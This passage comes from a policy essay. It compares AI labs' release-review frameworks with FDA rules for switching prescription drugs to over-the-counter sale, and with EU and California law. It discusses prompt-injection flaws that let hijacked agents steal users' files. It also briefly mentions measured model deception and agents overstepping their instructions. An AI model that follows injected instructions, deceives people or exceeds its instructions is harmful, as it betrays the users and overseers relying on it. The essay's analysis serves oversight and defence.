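The leading AI companies also publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The current ones are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. At the time, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

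All four are about very large harms:

| Framework | Harm it covers | What starts a new review | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
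| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Evidence that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | The same |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophes, such as threats to human existence | A significantly more capable model, plus a report every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
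| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm and, in some areas, significant harm | A new frontier model, or a new version with materially greater abilities | "The appropriate governance function" |

There is a good case for this focus, since a company has a limited number of expert reviewers and nobody can undo a biological attack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both point out that they handle other risks through other policies. But the public can see much less of those policies, which cover the flaws in Cowork, Antigravity and the talking toys.

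OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" among its reasons for a review. Its examples include "significant new features", so a new product built on an old model could count. But the change must also make OpenAI's existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable", and those reports concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A friendlier interface for office workers would not change their conclusions.

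The framework also treats users mainly as possible attackers. One of its safeguards is to give a dangerous capability to trusted people first, then widen access while watching for abuse. This could reveal criminals among the new users, but it would not show whether the new users can protect themselves.

An appendix of illustrative safeguards comes closer to addressing that question. One example is a monitor that flags an agent's actions for a person to respond to. OpenAI suggests supporting this safeguard with studies showing that "users with the relevant level of expertise" reliably understood the flags and acted before significant harm occurred. The same kind of study with ordinary subscribers would settle much of the argument about approval prompts in Cowork and Dots.

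OpenAI's decision process resembles NIST's. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designated person then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI is therefore clear about who accepts the risk, as it was when its leadership approved Dots in September.

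The newer Frontier Governance Framework has a better provision for reuse. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its justification and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For Dots, one such condition might be that many users tell their agents never to ask for permission. But OpenAI does not specifically promise to publish these conditions, so outsiders may not know when one has been met.

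For models subject to EU law, OpenAI also commits to updating its risk report if the reasons for accepting the risk have weakened. One example it gives is when "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A new product could meet this condition even if the model had not changed. OpenAI also routinely checks its most capable models every six months, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have stayed much the same. The routine check could therefore miss a large increase in users, unless someone applied the broader commitment.

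Anthropic requires an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. Offering an old model to a new audience does not trigger this requirement. But Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every model it offers to the public, and in each one it must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report. Anthropic should therefore notice within about six months if a safeguard against catastrophe has lapsed, even if it has released nothing new. There is no comparable public timetable for a flaw like the one in Cowork's allowlist.

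GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original, stricter commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they justify a decision largely by the risks from rival models, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

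Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. The company may consider the size of a release, since a small private trial is less dangerous than a public launch, but only after the model has reached one of the framework's capability levels. Below those levels, it considers the model acceptable for deployment regardless of how many users it has.

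It is also hard to tell who at Google makes the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis by frontierrisk, calls the framework's new governance section "thin". The section refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures but names no official or committee that accepts the remaining risk.

### Would Cowork's launch have triggered a review?

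Only Anthropic's policy applied to Cowork, but comparing the launch with all the texts shows which kinds of change they would catch.

Under NIST's framework, an official would have had to sign for Cowork, because it was a new system that gave an agent access to folders on users' computers. The flaw Rehberger reported in October would have belonged on the list of open weaknesses. But Anthropic had first closed his report as out of scope, and the procedure can't bring a flaw to an official's attention if nobody has recorded it.

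The Preparedness Framework would probably not have required a review. Cowork arguably added significant new features, but the theft of a loan estimate doesn't affect whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Cowork also wasn't a large advance in what agents could do, since it reused Claude Code's agent.

OpenAI's newer framework is harder to apply. It mentions integrations that could materially increase risk, and access to private folders is one, but it is less clear whether the harm would be large enough. One stolen loan estimate would cause nowhere near $1 billion in losses, but an attack that spread widely might, so an ordinary flaw can become severe just because the product is popular. If a malicious document reached a million people, an average loss of $1,000 would total $1 billion. With ten million people, an average loss of $100 would be enough.

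Even then, the theft would have to fit one of the framework's four risk categories. The loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it, but a hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, so whether it acts autonomously is debatable. Cowork also launched to a small group of subscribers. The framework would probably not have required a review in January, though the case for one would have grown with each expansion.

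Anthropic's own policy at the time, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), would not have required one either. According to its changelog, the policy had since October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of how far a model's training had been scaled up) or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. A new product built on existing models met neither condition. The current version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest on 2 December, would also not require one. Nor would Google DeepMind's framework, because the models had not changed.

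Anthropic did not break its policy by launching Cowork with the flaw, and it rethought the approval prompts even though the policy did not require it to. Some other review evidently took place, but its scope isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone was supposed to check the allowlist.

OpenAI's expansion of Dots in December is a similar borderline case. A larger audience is not among the examples in the Preparedness Framework, but it might count as a change in use under the newer text if OpenAI judged that the risk had materially increased.

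### Ordinary launch reviews at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft has published more than most companies about how it reviews ordinary products. According to its 2010 guidance, the final security review that Lipner and Howard described can end in three ways. The product may pass, or it may pass with exceptions, in which case the team logs the problems it can't yet solve and fixes them in the next release. The third outcome is that the security adviser and the product team can't agree, and the team must either meet more of the requirements or ask executives to decide.

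Logging an exception means accepting a risk until a deadline, but that deadline applies to only one product. If another team builds something from the same component before the next release, that team has to find the exception on its own.

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard deals more directly with a change of use. Before developing an AI system, a team assesses the system's intended uses and the people it could affect. The team must update this assessment at least once a year, before each new stage of release, and whenever it adds an intended use. Under a rule like this, turning a programmer's agent into an office assistant would clearly require an updated assessment.

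Such a rule can't guarantee that the team will find an inherited flaw, because someone can describe the new users accurately without knowing about an old security report. The rule should have applied to Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which still leaked data through images. The completed assessment isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft missed the leak or considered it and misjudged it.

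The best-known account of Google's launch reviews is in a 2016 book about its engineering practices. Google defined a launch as any new code that visibly changed an application for outside users. A checklist from about 2005 covered expected traffic, dependence on other services, and security design. Google asked how many people would use a product mainly to make sure it had enough machines. The checklist is too old to show what Google asked before it released Antigravity.

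### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic handled the release of its Mythos models very differently from the flaw in Cowork. In April 2026 it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at hacking, and it judged the potential damage too great for a general release. Instead it began Project Glasswing, which gave the model to what Anthropic described as a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure.

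The company also announced that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This condition made the April decision provisional, and outsiders could ask whether the company had met it.

In early June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports. On 9 June, it released a new model of the same class in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public.

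Fable 5's additional safeguards block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If they flag a request as dangerous hacking, the system automatically sends it to a less capable Opus model, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a summary of the system card by the software vendor Bike4Mind.

This control suits a wider audience because it does not depend on the user's skill. An accountant gets the same protection as a programmer, and neither has to read a command. Anthropic had followed the same principle when it built Cowork around a virtual machine instead of the approval prompts that Claude Code first relied on. Here it applied the principle to the specific danger that had kept the model from public release.

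### What Anthropic tested, and what remained

Axios reports that in recent testing Mythos needed just 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, which confirmed that the danger was still there. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it believed that the safeguards would keep the public from using this ability, not because the model was weaker or because it had decided that its April fears were exaggerated.

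Anthropic also ran an automated assessment of how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for example by deceiving people or cooperating with misuse. The level was low and similar to Opus 4.8's, an earlier model. In its launch post, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar to Mythos 5's because the two share the same underlying model.

That inference is reasonable. The safeguards change which requests the model answers, and there is no obvious reason for them to make it more deceptive. But a similar level of misbehavior could do more harm after a public release, because the public is a much larger group than Glasswing's partners and its members are less likely to notice when a model has misled them.

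The safeguards themselves were the main remaining weakness. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, so anyone who gets a request past the safeguards may be able to use those abilities. In May, Anthropic had acknowledged that any probabilistic defense will miss something. Its example was a classifier in Claude Code that automatically approves routine actions and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions. Fable 5's safeguards do a different job and may do it much better, but people are deliberately trying to get past them.

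Blocking dangerous requests also does little about prompt injection, because a user whose tax return is stolen may have asked only for a summary. Anthropic measures vulnerability to prompt injection separately. In one outside benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7, which predates the Fable release, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. The safeguards that made a Mythos-class model fit for the public were designed mainly to protect other people from its users, so they would not stop a stranger from turning the model against a user.

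### After the release

On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the model's system card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. The correction did not reflect a new finding, but a buyer who had read only the original summary would have had the wrong rating.

Another revision concerned Fable 5's restrictions on helping to develop advanced language models, which at launch worked differently from its other safeguards. Anthropic later changed the card to explain that they were "no longer different in nature" from the rest. The company was therefore willing to reconsider a control soon after release, and it recorded the change publicly.

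Access may also have been interrupted. Bike4Mind mentions a "suspension notice" on Anthropic's launch announcement, but that is not enough to establish what Anthropic suspended or why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same two-part release on 1 September, so any interruption did not end the arrangement.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause is to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The company had first let the public use this class of model because of safeguards of this kind.

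### Why this decision and not the smaller ones?

Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required it to reopen the Mythos decision. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. None is specifically about hacking, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for it. Anthropic clarified on 2 April 2026 that it could pause a deployment even when the policy did not oblige it to. It seems to have restricted Mythos Preview largely at its own discretion, and it could have used the same discretion to delay Cowork.

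The size of the possible harm is a better explanation. A model that writes exploits quickly could help criminals attack hospitals and power companies, whose patients and customers may never have used Claude. A warning on a help page is useless to them. In Cowork, the victims would mostly be Anthropic's own users, whom the company had told to avoid sensitive files and watch for suspicious actions. A company can more easily convince itself that a risk is acceptable if it has warned the people who bear it, even when they can't reasonably be expected to follow the warning.

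The two decisions also differed in how easy they were to forget. Anthropic had announced the Mythos restriction, attached a condition to it and given access to organizations that knew others were waiting. When it released Fable 5, reporters compared the release with what the company had promised in April. The Cowork flaw began as a bug report about another product, with no announced condition or date that would have prompted the people preparing Cowork's launch to revisit it.

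The commercial incentives also differed. A restriction costs a company sales every day, so someone inside has a reason to keep asking whether to lift it. There is less reason to reopen a decision to accept a flaw, because doing so may delay a product and the flaw does the company little harm until an attacker uses it. Anthropic may have reviewed Mythos carefully for good reasons, but the review also led to a product it could sell. The release of Fable 5 is therefore only moderate evidence that a company will reopen a decision when the likely result is a delay.

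The November pause is stronger evidence, because Anthropic stopped releasing something it could have sold. OpenAI also accepted some loss of convenience when it restricted ChatGPT agent because of the agent's wider reach. Companies can reconsider a decision even when this hurts their short-term interests. But the November pause and the April restriction were both about what dangerous people might do with a powerful model.

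A company could treat smaller flaws in a similar way with little effort. When it decides not to fix one, it could name the person responsible and record what would reopen the decision. For the flaw in Claude.ai, one line would have been enough, saying that the flaw should be reviewed again before any product gives the agent access to files on a user's computer. Cowork gave the agent that access from its first day, so it would have met the condition.

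This would not help with an assumption that nobody has noticed. Before October 2025, Anthropic's engineers may never have realized that a thief could collect data at the company's own address, in which case they could not have written a condition about it. Rehberger reported this to the company well before the launch.

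## Laws that require a new review when the users or the use change

A company that sets its own conditions for reopening a decision can ignore them. US drug law requires a new review in one common case, when a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter. Even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug decades ago, the company must show that people can use it safely with only the label to guide them.

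A doctor who prescribes a drug checks that it suits the patient, explains how to take it and may notice if something goes wrong. The doctor is in effect a compensating control, and that control is missing when the drug is sold over the counter. The FDA therefore wants evidence that the label can replace it.

### Three studies of a label

In a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA (2023) describes three kinds of study:

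- **Label comprehension.** Usually 300 to 600 people read the label and answer questions about it, often about what an imaginary customer should do. They can look back at the label as often as they like.
- **Self-selection.** People read the label and say whether the drug is okay for them personally. Some of these studies recruit only people who should say no, without telling them why they were chosen.
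- **Actual use.** People take the drug home and use it for weeks or months, recording what they do.

Someone may understand a warning about liver disease but not realize it applies to them, or realize it does and take the pill anyway. The FDA notes in its guidance on comprehension studies that the results don't predict how people will behave.

Before each study, the maker sets a target for the share of correct answers, typically 90% for the most serious warnings. The result has to meet the target even after subtracting the margin of error. If 92.5% of 475 people answer correctly, the margin is about 2.5 points, so the result only just passes. The FDA also asks for about a third of participants to have limited literacy, because a good average can hide poor results in one group.

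FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) lists a "new nonprescription target population" among the reasons to run a self-selection study. Marketing a drug to a new group can therefore call for a study, even if the drug is already sold without a prescription. The guidance is only a recommendation, but a maker that ignores it risks having its application refused.

### Lovastatin: a label that people understood but could not apply

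Merck spent years trying to sell lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, without a prescription. Most people understood the individual parts of the label. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, report that over 90% knew what the drug treated, how much to take and how often. But customers also had to combine their age, cholesterol level, medical history and other medicines into one decision. Of 209 people who thought they could start the drug immediately, only 3 met every condition. (Catlin and Brass attribute this result to an actual use study, but an FDA summary quoted in Public Citizen's *Testimony on Public Health Dangers of Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Lovastatin (Mevacor)* attributes it to a comprehension study.)

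The FDA's advisers voted 20–3 against the drug in 2005. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reported that many people in the actual use study had relied on a doctor's advice to choose correctly. The study had therefore partly tested doctors' advice, the control that the new sale would remove.

Merck redesigned the label and tested it on more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop. About 72% made the right decision, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. Most of the right decisions were to rule the drug out. In one group of 662, 439 people correctly said no and only 34 correctly said yes. About 75% of those who decided to buy the drug were unsuitable for it, according to an FDA reviewer's figure that Wolfe, who opposed the sale, cited to the advisers in *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*.

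Both percentages can be correct because they count different people. A test of approval prompts would have the same problem. If 95 of an agent's 100 requests are harmless and the user approves all 100, the user has made the right decision 95% of the time but stopped none of the five dangerous requests. The useful figure is the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses.

*FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (FDAnews, 2007) reports that the agency's reviewers found that choosing a drug from cholesterol numbers and risk factors was hard to explain, however well Merck designed the label. The FDA had already refused the switch to over-the-counter sale twice, and in December 2007 its advisers voted 10–2 against a third attempt. Thomas Pickering of Columbia University, one of the two in favor, argued that many people who needed such a drug were going without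 it. His argument was serious, but the people Merck wanted to help could not reliably tell whether the drug was right for them.

### Opill: approval despite weak results

Opill is a contraceptive pill that the FDA first approved for prescription use in 1973. Its maker, HRA Pharma, applied in 2022 to sell it over the counter. The company and the FDA read the same studies quite differently:

| Result | Company's analysis | FDA's analysis |
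|---|---|---|
| Women with a history of breast cancer who correctly said the pill was not for them | 199 of 205 (97%) | 195 of 206 (95%) |
| People in a general group who should have said no, and did | 66 of 78 (85%) | 25 of 92 (27%) |
| Users who took the pill on at least 85% of days | 85% | 59% if impossible records count as failures |

The large gap in the second row comes partly from how the company and the FDA counted unsuitable people who said the pill was okay for them but then declined to buy it. The company counted them as having refused correctly, but the FDA did not, because people also decline to buy things for reasons unrelated to their health. The two sides also disagreed about who was medically unsuitable. *Evaluation of consumer self-selection of a proposed over-the-counter, progestin-only daily oral contraceptive*, by Sober, Bradford and colleagues, later gave another figure,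 66 of 102.

The third row depends on users' diaries, and 261 of the 883 users recorded taking more pills than the study had given them. The company suspected that some of them had kept reporting because it paid them for each completed diary day. The FDA could not rule out that they had misunderstood the directions, and it worried that other diaries were wrong too.

The comprehension study missed its target on 7 of 14 important messages, by the FDA's count. Many people confused "do not use" with "ask a doctor", and people with limited literacy made some errors more often. For example, 88% of people with normal literacy correctly answered a question about using a condom after a late or missed pill, compared with 71% of those with limited literacy.

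Even so, the advisers unanimously supported the switch, and the FDA (2023) approved it on 13 July. The FDA acknowledged that the data "had some limitations" but judged that preventing unintended pregnancies outweighed the risks. Contraceptives already sold without a prescription, such as condoms, have failure rates above 10% in the first year of typical use, so even an imperfectly used pill could be an improvement.

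The law required HRA to test the pill on its new users and required the FDA to justify its decision, but the law did not require every test to succeed. No such law required OpenAI to test Dots on new subscribers before making Dots available on its $20 plan.

The drug studies probably make the labels look more effective than they are. Catlin and Brass point out that people behave more carefully when they know they are being studied, and that fewer than half of customers read a whole label before taking a medicine. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence of safety in ordinary use, though failing them is a strong warning.

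### The same trigger in software and AI law

No comparable rule covers software in general. The main European and Californian texts each contain part of one:

| Law or code | When it applies | Does a less technical audience alone trigger a review? | Does prompt injection count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, main rules from 11 December 2027 | Possibly, if the intended purpose changes | A demonstrated route probably does; the general weakness is unclear |
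| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Originally from August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay in 2025 | Possibly, but only for high-risk systems | Yes, as an attack that high-risk systems must resist |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; supports duties that began that August | Only if it undermines the case for accepting a very large risk | Only as a route to such a risk |
| California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | No | Only as a route to catastrophe |

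The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, comes closest to banning known unfixed flaws. Its rules, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), require companies to sell these products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

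This ban starts in December 2027. Makers already have to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) compare this duty with the American idea of known exploited vulnerabilities. Products on the market before the main rules start are exempt from most of them unless the maker substantially modifies the product.

If the ban had applied, the upload route in Cowork would probably have broken it. Rehberger had already reported the equivalent route in Claude.ai, and PromptArmor's demonstration used Cowork's ordinary settings. At launch, Anthropic could have argued that it knew about the flaw only in another product, but it could not have argued this after PromptArmor published.

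The Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply to the general weakness of language models. On a plain reading, that weakness is known and exploitable, but if that were enough to trigger the ban, nobody could lawfully sell an agent that reads other people's documents. The Act leaves some room for such products, because the ban applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Sorena, a compliance vendor, stresses that products need not be free of every vulnerability.

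Under a sensible reading of the Act, a company could sell an agent if its other safeguards stop a misled model from doing serious damage, but not if someone has demonstrated a way to steal files through it. The Act does not mention prompt injection, so regulators and courts will have to decide.

A new audience may also matter under the Act. A maker must assess the risks of a product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, including what needs protecting. A change to the intended purpose, which the maker's advertising helps to define, counts as a substantial modification. Google's Knowledge Work layout for Antigravity might be such a change, because Google promotes it for jobs such as finance and law. Opening Dots to a cheaper plan probably would not be, because its purpose stayed the same. Any separate product, such as Cowork, needs its own assessment before it goes on sale.

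The Act also requires a company that builds someone else's component into its product to check that component with due care and to report any vulnerability it finds to the component's maintainer. After fixing a flaw, a product's maker must publish enough information for users to tell which product was affected. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had trouble justifying release notes that didn't disclose the sandbox flaw to Claude Code's users.

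### Duties attached to risky uses and powerful models

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job or loan applicants. Their makers must assess them before sale and again after any substantial modification, including an unforeseen change that alters the intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, so a tool assessed for trained recruiters might need a new assessment before its maker offers it to shop managers.

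When choosing safeguards, the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to consider the technical knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the people or organizations using it. The maker must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and guard against trusting it too readily. If these duties covered every AI agent, a company would probably have to check whether office workers understood an approval prompt designed for programmers before giving it to them. But a general office assistant is not normally high-risk, so the duties would not have applied to Cowork.

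The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to make a model produce errors, which would include prompt injection. It does not separately ban known exploitable vulnerabilities. However, Clifford Chance notes that a high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will count as meeting the AI Act's, so the unsettled question about prompt injection affects both laws.

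The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The AI Act sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the EU's Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have good reason to think their case for accepting a risk no longer holds, for example because of a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it.

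That is close to the trigger that a reused component needs, and OpenAI's voluntary framework contains a similar commitment. But the Code is about systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and an accountant's stolen tax return is far too small to be one. The AI Act treats a model's number of users as one sign that it may pose a systemic risk, so a very large new audience could matter, but the users' lack of technical skill would not count by itself.

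California's SB 53 is narrower, requiring a developer to publish a report only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Putting an unchanged model into a friendlier product would not require a new report. The largest developers must explain how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need one. Each report must list the model's intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

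### Should software have a rule like the one for drugs?

An obvious objection to requiring a new review is that it delays products. HRA applied in June 2022 and waited 13 months for approval. HBW Insight's *First OTC Oral Contraceptive Has Advisory Panel's Unanimous Support* reports that the FDA postponed its advisers' meeting to examine the impossible diaries, and that the company expected its deadline to move by 90 days. Anthropic said it built Cowork in about a week and a half. A year-long review would keep many useful products from appearing and would hurt small companies most.

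But a software company could run a much smaller study. Hossain and colleagues needed only 80 volunteers to compare two approval prompts. In the FDA's terms, people correctly refused 45% of unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt and 76% with the better one, both well below 90%. A 90% target may be too strict for an agent that sorts holiday photos, but a company selling one that handles tax returns should have to explain why a lower figure is acceptable. The company could skip the study if the product doesn't depend on the user's judgment, for instance because it has no network access.

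Software makers can also correct mistakes faster than drug makers. Anthropic could send its new proxy to Cowork's users, but a drug maker can't change a pill that a patient has already taken. This is a good reason to make the review before launch lighter, but a weaker reason to skip it, because an update can't recover a stolen file. The speed also helps only once a company decides to act, as the delay in closing the upload route showed.

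The hardest objection to answer is that software has no clear line like the one between prescription and over-the-counter drugs. A coding agent's first users already include beginners, and its audience may broaden a little every month, so any threshold for a new review would be partly arbitrary. Companies could also describe their products in ways that avoid the review, as some toy sellers did with age labels.

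A rule could avoid much of this if it were based on the control instead of the person. A company that relies on users to spot a bad command or give narrow instructions would have to test whether the people it now advertises to can do so, and test again when it advertises to others. Google would then have had to test Antigravity's approval prompts on people in sales and finance before launching the Knowledge Work layout. Whether OpenAI would have had to test again when it expanded Dots would remain debatable, because subscribers on the two plans may be much alike, but the company could at least have checked how often the new subscribers gave very permissive instructions.

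Drug regulators also have an option between approval and refusal. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets a company sell a drug without a prescription if the company adds a safeguard beyond the label to help people choose or use the drug correctly. A software regulator could similarly let a company offer an agent to the public with network access off by default, and let the company change that default once it had shown that ordinary users could manage the risk.
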